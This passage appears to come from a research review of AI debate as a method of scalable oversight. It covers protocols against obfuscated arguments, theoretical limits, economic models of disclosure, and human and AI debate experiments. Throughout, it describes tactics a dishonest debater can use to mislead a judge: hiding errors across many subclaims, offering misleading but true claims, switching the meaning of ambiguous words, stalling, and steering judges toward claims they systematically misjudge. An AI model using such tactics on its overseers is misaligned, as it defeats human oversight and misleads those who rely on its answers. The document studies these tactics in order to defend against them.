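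The proof of soundness shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to find him. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice has a test that can tell his estimates from the truth, the proof uses that test to correct them, then looks for another. A theorem limits how many corrections are needed, so the final Bob isn't much larger than Alice. But nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires true answers that may take exponential time to compute. Training would have to find a good Bob some other way.

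The bound on Bob's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, because he has to give a probability for every combination of answers. It contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99. The guarantee is therefore practical only if each claim is split into few subclaims.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on the forum post asked what happens if Alice can find the flaw and Bob can't. Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger Alice could use arguments Bob can't defend against.

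### How much error an argument can survive

The number ρ measures how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up to doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's true answer has at most an ε chance of changing to a wrong one. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion never has more than a ρ × ε chance of changing.

If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do becomes false when a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be wrong, because only half of all the studies then support the drug. Suppose exactly a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, chosen at random. Each then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the claim is certain to be false. A doubt of 1/4 about each study has become a doubt of 1 about the claim, which is four times as large, so ρ = 4.

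If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, the failure of any one of those 50 changes the conclusion. If one of them is chosen at random to fail, each has only a 1 in 50 chance of failing, but the conclusion is again certain to change, so ρ = 50.

A dishonest Bob could exploit a high ρ by splitting one large error into many small ones. Suppose his probability for a true claim is too low by 0.8. If ρ = 4, he must be wrong by at least 0.2 about some subclaim to keep his numbers consistent, and by at least 0.05 about some claim at the level below. His error can shrink by a factor of up to four per level, so the protocol multiplies the payments by four per level. Alice then earns enough to make up for earlier losses whenever she exposes the error. If ρ = 50 and the payments still grow only by a factor of four, Bob can hide the same error in subclaims that are each off by 0.016, and Alice earns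 too little for exposing him.

The first preprint, from June 2025, mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chances that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones. The corrected version of July 2026 uses marginal probabilities, each subclaim's overall chance of being true.

The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose 66 of 99 studies favour the drug and each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that at least 17 are wrong, which would remove the majority, is less than one in a thousand. But if they fail in groups of 17, perhaps because laboratories share faulty equipment, the majority can disappear almost 40% of the time, even though each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong. A 10% limit on the conditional probabilities excludes this case, because one failure makes others more likely, but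 the corrected definition limits the marginal probabilities and so allows it. An argument that is stable under the corrected definition can therefore withstand errors that come in groups.

### Picking a claim at random

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim to debate next. When the debate reaches the bottom level, a person checks the remaining claim.

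To make this choice, Bob considers every set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them, which the researchers call a sensitive block. He gives each subclaim a weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, while keeping the total as low as possible. Complexity theorists call this minimum total the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of the corrected 2025 paper.

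If 66 of 99 studies support Alice, every sensitive block includes at least 17 of those 66. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or slightly under 4. If only 50 support her, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

If the total weight is above an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she is wrong about must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their combined weight is at least 1 and the total is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. Over *d* levels, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

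Suppose each claim splits into 99 parts and the argument is three levels deep, so there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 190 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching it. Each run ends in a single human judgment, so this takes about 190 judgments, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would take almost a million.

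| Support needed at each split | ρ | Chance of catching a lie per run | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with two thirds in favour | 4 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| Majority, with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 parts must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the last case, it would be quicker to check every claim once.

Bob can do this without knowing any medicine or which studies are wrong, because he only has to see how the conclusion depends on the studies. The guarantee also holds for every question, while the 2025 guarantee holds only on average. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice lies, so her strategy has to be fixed before he can find his. In the protocol described here, following the rules honestly is best for each debater whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training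 more stable.

### Why better rules may not help

The same researchers proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can learn what a person would say about a claim only by asking. In the proof, Bob and the judge work together and can see the whole argument. However they choose their questions, there is some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion but that they are unlikely to ask about. If they ask *m* questions, the chance that they ask about any error in that set is at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

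To be right 95% of the time, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 58 questions, while the protocol needs about 190. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different, because checking a repeated claim once could settle many of them.

The 58 questions include those Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say, so the limit doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge checks one step but Bob has to examine every step.

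Stronger protocols exist for computations whose code everyone can read, because the verifier can use the structure of the code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could apply these methods to human judgment, because that would require something like reading the code behind the judgment. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgment might help, or whether a protocol could make better use of what Bob knows about the subject.

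A similar limit appears when there is no opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth, and they try to make do with one system. In one of their protocols, the system records all the human judgments its answer relies on, in a form it can't alter later. The verifier then checks a random sample. If the answer is known to stay the same when up to a tenth of the judgments are wrong, a false answer requires errors in more than a tenth, and 20 random checks will miss all of them at most about 12% of the time.

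This works only for answers that stay the same when some of the judgments behind them are wrong. If an answer depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. Human judgments contain mistakes anyway, so Chen and colleagues consider it natural to require answers that don't change because of a few errors. They suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people to produce such answers.

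### Honest chains of reasoning

If an argument needs all of its *n* parts to be true, ρ = *n*, so a proof with 1,024 necessary steps has ρ = 1,024. If Alice presents it in a single split under a limit of 4, she loses immediately, even if every step is correct.

Alice could divide the proof into halves, and keep halving until she reaches the individual steps. Each split has two parts, so ρ = 2, which is below the limit. But this takes ten levels, so a single run has only a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of exposing a false proof. The judge would need about 3,000 runs to be 95% sure of catching an error, but could be certain by checking all 1,024 steps. However Alice arranges the proof, it is either rejected under the rules or saves the judge no work.

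Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust an argument that relies on uncertain judgments and fails if any of them is wrong. That is reasonable for many subjects, since small doubts about a thousand steps add up to a large doubt. But the restriction makes little sense for mathematics, where a sound proof can have thousands of necessary steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could give mathematical claims to a proof-checking program such as Lean and debate only the rest.

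An honest debater can sometimes replace a fragile argument with a stable one. The 2025 paper proves that this is possible if each claim at the bottom of the tree has enough independent pieces of evidence. The debater takes majority votes among them, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's work on correcting errors. The protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish this separately. If 99 studies of the contaminant all use the same faulty hospital records, their agreement is little better evidence than a single study. When debaters use this method, soundness also depends on independence, so wrongly assuming it can let a false claim through.

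Voting also doesn't remove some chains of claims that must all be true. The case for the water filter requires that the filter removes the contaminant, the contaminant kills people, and five million people drink the water. The filter's advocate could support each claim with dozens of studies, but all three still have to be true. A chain of three is manageable, since ρ is only 3 at that split. A position that rests on a chain of 50 claims would be much harder to defend than one with 50 separate pieces of evidence, even if both were correct.

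Rules that stop obfuscation this way therefore create their own built-in advantage, favouring the side whose case consists of many separate pieces of evidence over the side whose case is a long derivation. How much this matters depends on how often the truth can only be defended by a long derivation, which the theorems don't establish.

### Does this solve the problem?

In the comments on the 2025 post, Barnes wrote that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. As she read the definition of stability at the time, it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct.

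Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, asked why she wasn't more persuaded. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the result should still be significant news to most other people who knew of the problem. Or she might have doubted that the small Bob in the proof would be useful in practice.

Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano had posed was how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one that looks the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved their original examples.

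She wanted rules that would separate arguments where the debaters would quickly find any flaw, such as Bob's proof that RSA-2048 is composite, from arguments where they would not, such as Alice's claims about its factors. A protocol based only on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors can't do this. The October 2026 protocol has stronger guarantees but covers the same class of stable arguments, so her objection applies to it as well.

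Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. The post says that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes thought they might, and that the people in her experiments might just have used poor tactics when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. It may translate a sentence correctly and still be unable to give a compact argument for the translation to a person who doesn't speak the language.

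Another commenter asked what happens if people consistently misjudge certain claims, for instance by finding pleasant ones more probable. Alice chooses how to split the question, so she could steer every debate toward claims that people misjudge in her favour. Irving called this a big issue. He explained that debate is a faster way to reach the verdict people would reach by examining every branch, so if their errors would make that verdict wrong, a sound protocol may only reach the wrong answer faster. He hoped that some protocols could be made to withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

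Pfau proposed an experiment to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would argue over questions such as whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or standard. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for such a claim would look like.

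## Models in which one side has to prove more than the other

Debate rules that guard against obfuscation favour a case built from many separate pieces of evidence. A short time limit handicaps such a case, because the debater may run out of turns before presenting all the evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model simple enough to calculate the size of this handicap.

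### Five facts and three turns

In the model, the world is a list of features, and the question is about something that depends on them. Both debaters see the value of every feature, but the judge knows only how likely each feature is to take each value. The debaters give their answers, then take turns revealing one feature at a time, for *N* turns each. The judge can check one feature per debate, which is enough to deter lying, so the debaters choose only which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

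Suppose the question is whether five features are all present. Each has an even chance of being present, and in fact all five are. Alice says yes and Bob says no. The judge initially gives Alice a 1 in 32 chance of being right, and this chance doubles each time she reveals one of the five. If each side gets three turns, Alice can only raise it to 1 in 4, so Bob wins even though he spends his turns on features that have nothing to do with the question. Four turns each would produce a tie, and Alice would need five to prove her case. If one of the five features had been absent, Bob could have proved his case in a single turn.

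If the debaters may answer with any probability, both do best by answering 25%, because the judge will settle on that probability. Training them to win would therefore teach both the wrong answer.

Kovařík and Carey prove that *N* turns per debater are enough to reach the right answer if it depends on at most *N* features, because the honest debater can then reveal them all without help. If the answer depends on one more feature, the debate can end in an answer that is as wrong as possible.

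Claims that rest on independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car, are at risk too, as well as claims that need every part to be true. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some amount, and both debaters do best by using their strongest pieces. Say the odds start out even, Alice has ten pieces that each double the odds in her favour, and Bob has three that each cut them to a quarter. All the evidence together favours Alice by 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1. With three turns each, the judge hears evidence worth 8 to 64, which puts the odds at 8 to 1 against her. She needs seven turns to come out ahead.

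Short debates work better when a few features matter far more than the rest. In another version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. After each debater has taken nine turns, the error is at most an eighth of the range of possible answers.

### Claims that use up the judge's patience

Bob can also make Alice use up turns. Suppose her case for the water filter relies on a laboratory report, and Bob reveals that the laboratory lost its licence that year. This is true but misleading, because the laboratory got its licence back before it ran the tests. Both events are so unlikely that the judge had no reason to consider either beforehand. Even after the judge learns that the laboratory lost its licence, it still seems very unlikely to the judge that the laboratory got it back, so the judge stops trusting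 the report until Alice uses a turn to explain.

A question can allow many misleading claims, and Kovařík and Carey show that countering just one may take several facts. If Alice needs two of her three turns for her own case, she can answer one misleading claim but not two. If Bob speaks last, he can save such a claim for the end, when she can't reply.

On some questions the judge sides with whoever spoke last. This happens, for example, when the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features are present, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be absent. Revealing a feature that is present reverses the judge's answer, because each time the judge feels sure that the remaining features are absent.

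Kovařík and Carey derive a warning sign from this. If reversing the order of speakers changes the judge's final estimate, the debate can be off by at least half that change. For example, if the judge ends at 70% when Alice speaks last and 30% when Bob does, the debate can be off by 20 points or more. But the absence of a gap does little to show that the debate is accurate. In the debate over five features, for example, the judge ends at 25% whoever speaks last.

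The model leaves out debaters' ability to make broad claims and let the opponent try to refute them, which Kovařík and Carey consider critical to the success of debate. If Alice may state that all five features are present, and Bob loses unless he names one that is absent, she needs only one turn. The argument tree works this way, which moves the burden to Bob.

### What silence tells the judge

The judge in this model treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. A shrewder judge would notice that Bob knows all five features and could have won by revealing an absent one. Since he never did, all five must be present, and Alice must be right.

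Long before AI debate, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* whether competition between advocates brings out all the relevant facts when the advocates can withhold evidence but can't fake it. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the advocates' interests. If the decision maker lacks either quality, competition is not generally enough. But when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less sophistication and less information.

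*Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test* (Kim, 2016) describes an earlier model by Milgrom that shows why one advocate can be enough. Suppose a seller can prove the quality of a product, on a scale from 1 to 10, but may also stay silent. If buyers assume that silence means average quality, every seller with a better product will speak up. Silence then means below-average quality, so the best of the remaining sellers speak up, and this continues until only the sellers of the worst products have no reason to speak. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have proved and why the seller might hide it.

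The buyer's sophistication matters less when there are two opposed advocates. Demougin and Fluet (2007) give the essential step in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, which is that any piece of evidence favours one party or the other, and that party will disclose it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a more general condition, that in every possible state of the world some party wants that state known.

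This requires that the party who would benefit from a fact knows it and has time to present it. Alice, with three turns for five features, doesn't have the time, and Bob may not have the knowledge. Suppose that if one of the two unrevealed features were absent, Bob would notice and say so with probability *e*. If he says nothing, the judge's confidence in Alice should be

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − *e*)).

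That probability is 62.5% if Bob would notice four times in five, and 40% if he would notice half the time. The judge should side with Alice if *e* is above two thirds. In an obfuscated argument, *e* is close to zero, so the probability stays near 25%.

### Placing the burden of proof

If both sides may lack evidence, a judge also needs a rule for deciding cases in which neither side proves anything. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears the two opposing parties. It proves that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator's own investigation would on average yield as much information as the parties have. By placing the burden of proof on one party, the arbitrator can learn something even when neither party proves anything.

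Kim works through a model of this type in which one piece of hidden evidence usually points to the truth. Each side has an expert who finds the evidence with a known probability, reveals it if it helps that side, and otherwise says nothing.

Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and Alice's expert finds it 80% of the time but Bob's only 40%. Neither expert will produce anything in 24% of cases if Alice is right, and in 56% if she is wrong. Most of the difference comes from cases in which her expert found unfavourable evidence and hid it. If the judge had no opinion beforehand, silence from both sides should leave the judge only 30% confident in Alice:

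0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30.

The judge should therefore rule for Bob unless Alice proves her case. In Kim's model, when the judge starts out undecided and both experts are biased, the burden of proof falls on the side whose expert is more likely to find the evidence. This unequal burden improves the verdicts because it offsets that side's better access to the facts.

The burden of proof also changes what each side gains by hiding evidence. Kim shows that the side with the burden does equally well with an honest expert and a biased one, because if its expert stays silent to hide unfavourable evidence, that side loses anyway. The other side still wins more often with a biased expert.

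A burden of proof affects what people disclose only if they know about it in advance. Demougin and Fluet consider a patient who sues a doctor for negligence but has only basic records. If doctors expect to lose on those records alone, careful ones will produce the rest of the file, so failing to produce it looks suspicious. If they expect to win, they have no reason to produce more, and the court learns little from a missing file. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. The law can settle which one holds by stating who bears the burden, or a judge can announce during the trial who will win if nobody adds anything. The judge of an AI debate could make the same announcement before the last round.

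### When the judge can hear only two arguments

The rules of a debate can also make up for a lack of time. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) considers a question with five aspects, each of which favours Alice or Bob. Whoever is favoured by at least three should win. Both debaters know all five aspects, neither can lie, and each can mention only aspects that favour their own side. The judge has time to hear two arguments in total.

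The five aspects can favour Alice or her opponent in 32 combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead to the wrong verdict. If only Alice speaks and wins by naming any two aspects in her favour, the judge is wrong in the ten cases where exactly two favour her. A better rule divides the aspects into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requires the two she names to come from the same group. If three or more favour her, at least two must share a group, so she can always win when she deserves to. She wins wrongly only if exactly two favour her and they share a group, which happens in four cases.

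If both speak at once, with one argument each, the best rule makes five mistakes on average. If Bob speaks after Alice, the best rule makes only three. One such rule is:

| Alice argues | Bob wins if he replies with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The rule works because Bob's reply also shows which arguments he could not make. If Alice argues aspect 1 and Bob answers with aspect 3, he has admitted that aspect 2 favours Alice. Although all the aspects carry equal weight, aspect 2 is a good answer to aspect 1, while aspects 1 and 3 are not good answers to each other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like 1 and 3.

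People seem to sense this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing over which of two television channels was better. An opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday. A listener may suspect that someone who skips Wednesday is hiding unfavourable evidence about that day.

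The best rules are awkward to state in ordinary language, though. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a dispute about five capital cities, two of them in the Far East. Their example rule requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes, more than the two-group rule does with only one speaker.

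They also mention a procedure that makes no mistakes. Alice names three aspects and claims, without proof, that they favour her. Bob wins only if he shows that one of them favours him. As in the argument tree, the judge has to check only one item.

### Correcting for a known advantage

When nobody can remove an advantage, a judge who knows its size can still allow for it. Suppose that side A wins 80% of its debates when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds that A is right by the chance of that result if A is right, divided by its chance if A is wrong. A win for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by

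0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33.

B wins 40% of debates when B is right and 20% when B is wrong, so a win for B multiplies the odds in B's favour by

0.4 / 0.2 = 2.

A judge who starts undecided should be 57% confident in A after A wins, but 67% confident in B after B wins. By the swap test's formulas, being right adds 10 percentage points to a debater's chance of winning these debates, and arguing side A adds 20.

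After the correction, the judge can end up favouring the side that lost most of the debates. If A wins six of ten debates on the same question, the odds in A's favour are 1.33⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.35 to 1, so the judge should be 74% confident that B is right. A would have to win eight for the judge to be about 71% confident that A is right. This assumes that the ten results are independent given which side is right. If the same two models repeat the same arguments, ten debates may provide little more evidence than one.

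Someone has to estimate the two win rates from questions with known answers, and disputes about values don't have them. The estimates also need a fair amount of data. With 100 test questions on which A is right and 100 on which A is wrong, observed rates of 80% and 60% would give 95% confidence intervals of about 1.1 to 1.6 for the first multiplier and 1.3 to 3.2 for the second. Even precise rates are useful only if the test questions resemble the ones the judge will face. A debater's jargon might persuade the judge on physics questions but not on history questions.

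No correction can recover information that the verdict doesn't contain. In the debate over five features with three turns each, the judge always decides against Alice, whether she is right or wrong, so Bob's victory leaves the odds that she is right unchanged.

### When debaters learn from a judge's mistakes

AI debaters in training learn from every verdict they receive, even one that a person could discount. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, treats training as a long series of questions. For each question, the first debater proposes an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer, and they don't know in advance which arguments will persuade the judge.

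In one of its constructions, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments. If the true answer is no, the judge says no whatever the debaters argue. If it is yes, exactly one of the 40 arguments will convince the judge. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make ten mistakes and then know the answer.

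If the judge may wrongly say no up to five times, the debaters can't rule out an argument until it has failed six times. The search then takes up to 120 rounds and produces 60 mistakes, 50 more than with a reliable judge. The paper proves that if learning takes *d* mistakes with a reliable judge, *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*, whatever the strategy. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add little more than *k* mistakes in the long run.

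In these worst cases, the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm, but random errors can be just as damaging. In another construction, every question has the same answer, and three of the four possible combinations of arguments lead the judge to it. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the series. If the judge also errs in a third of the rounds whatever the debaters say, the verdict is right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts are then no better than coin flips, and the debaters keep being wrong half the time, no matter how many rounds they play.

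The outcome also depends on how the debaters' losses are counted. Suppose Bob tries to minimise the number of debates he could lose in the worst case. Alice might make an unanswerable argument every time, and then he would lose every debate whatever he did, so never challenging her counts as optimal. In one example from the paper, this leaves a one in four chance that Alice starts with a wrong answer and never has to change it. If only debates that Bob could have won count against him, he challenges her whenever he can, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

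Even with this better scoring, opposed debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. Suppose one question keeps coming back and the judge always answers it correctly, whatever the debaters say. Cooperating debaters get it wrong at most once, but opposed debaters can get it wrong half the time, forever. This is because the series might also contain questions on which Alice can only guess which argument will hold up, so no strategy can guarantee that she loses fewer than half her debates. Guessing afresh each time the repeated question returns gives her as good a guarantee as any other strategy, so it counts as optimal. She could do better by remembering the last verdict, but optimal play under this scoring doesn't require it.

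The paper suggests that training debaters to cooperate might be a promising and neglected approach. But its cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate for systems whose goals we can't take for granted.

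## What experiments with human debaters and judges found

In 2019, a team at OpenAI began holding debates between people to see whether the honest side would win in practice. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

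The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead many people. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the debaters must work out what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the melted ice fills exactly the space the cube had taken up below the surface. The team wanted puzzles that debaters understood deeply and that no single remark could settle. A puzzle about slinky springs caused trouble because videos showed what the springs did, but the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation.

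The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and they tended to rush. More capable judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but they still didn't reliably find the right answer. For later debates, Barnes and Christiano used a short test to screen lay judges, who had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the harder debate problems would still puzzle them.

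### Dishonest tactics and the rules against them

In the early debates, people wrote free-form text of up to 350 characters at a time, and dishonest debaters often managed to avoid answering questions. For example, when one honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and debaters often repeated the most compelling part of their case. The team therefore had each side state a few short claims and object to the other side's claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

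A dishonest debater could also break the problem down misleadingly and then make only true claims. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a case than when they presented their own. The new rules required both sides to build their cases at the same time. But an honest debater who had to dispute one claim still had no false claim to choose if they were all true. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding to every round the question of which answer was better, given everything both sides had said. The honest debater could dispute the answer to that question and explain why the true claims were misleading.

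Short claims made ambiguity a problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displaced by the ice and air stays the same, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and air together, it doesn't displace more water. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning helped defend the claim under attack, and the honest debater couldn't reliably expose the switch in 250 characters.

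The team responded to this tactic with cross-examination, in which the honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which claim will come under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. People can't be copied, so the team proposed two substitutes. A teammate who has read the debate only up to the ambiguous statement can answer, or the debaters can return to that statement and replay the debate from there.

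The rule that one claim leads to the next also let a dishonest debater stall. If a random draw decides who picks the next claim, that debater can raise the same question every time and keep the debate going forever. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points by exposing it, but a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

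Debaters also needed a way to express doubt without losing to someone who exaggerated. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The new rule compared the logarithms of those two probabilities instead. With logarithms to base 2, the dishonest debater gains about 0.03 points each time such a claim is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater has a net loss of about 12 points.

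Finally, an honest debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true, but not which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance wouldn't show that they conflict. Under the revised rules, the debater can give A a 50% chance and say that B has a 0% chance if A is true.

### What the argument trees showed

None of these rules let an honest debater defeat an argument whose flaw they couldn't find. Barnes ran into such an argument while playing both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure both would squirt equally far if there was no friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where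 the mistake was.

Barnes and Christiano later published obfuscated arguments for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They wrote each argument out as a tree and saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look over every claim. For comparison, they wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Each already had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree expanded. At the bottom, the two sides hardly disagreed, and the widest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%.

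A gap that small matters because if 30 independent claims each have a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%, so the judge has to tell near certainty from 96%. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the opponent says 96%, the honest debater scores higher under the logarithmic rule only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano noted that judges often needed 99% confidence or more, which they thought was probably too much to expect. In one of the honest trees, they expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on a particular claim. To avoid that, the debater would have to rebuild part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

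The trees show that someone who knows the physics can build such an argument for several puzzles, but not how often it would win, and the researchers reported no count of wins and losses. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". The researchers were also less sure that obfuscation was useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater can already evade questions and use ambiguous words. But people may be worse at this strategy than AI models would be, so even a careful count of human debates could understate the problem.

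### Debates about short stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) at New York University did count verdicts, but on questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Hired writers read a story and argued for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, using up to 500 characters plus one to three quotations. They earned a bonus of 50 cents when a judge chose the wrong answer they had argued for, and 10 cents when a judge chose the right one they had argued for.

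Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had appealed both to people who skimmed the story and to people who read it all. On those questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments.

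Those arguments didn't respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also gave judges up to five minutes per decision and let them abstain. With the arguments and rebuttals, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

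Debate helped when judges couldn't see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted. The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A judge could question the debaters and ask for more rounds, which slightly lowered the judge's score. For comparison, other sessions had a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with an adviser (*p* = 0.04). Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

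Michael and colleagues suggest that debate helped because judges couldn't skim the story, could ask questions and could let the debate continue until they were satisfied. The extra rounds may matter least, since judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were as accurate after one turn of an AI debate as after two. Hiding the story looks more important. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, AI judges couldn't see the story and AI debaters never saw each other's arguments. Before any debate training, the judge was right 73.1% of the time with the arguments and 67.2% without them. Arguments can therefore help a judge who has little other information, even if nobody rebuts them.

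The 2022 and 2023 studies also differed in what they compared debate with, which was a set of quotations chosen by both sides in 2022 and a single adviser in 2023. Nobody in the 2023 study judged from quotations alone, so some of debate's benefit there may come from seeing passages that both sides had picked. The amount of quoted text can't explain the benefit, because advisers quoted more per round than the two debaters together. The 2023 comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers began the debates in February and added the advisers only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months.

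When judges in the 2023 debates reported at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time. This overconfidence is a bad sign for the honest physics arguments, which often needed a judge who could be justifiably 99% sure of a claim.

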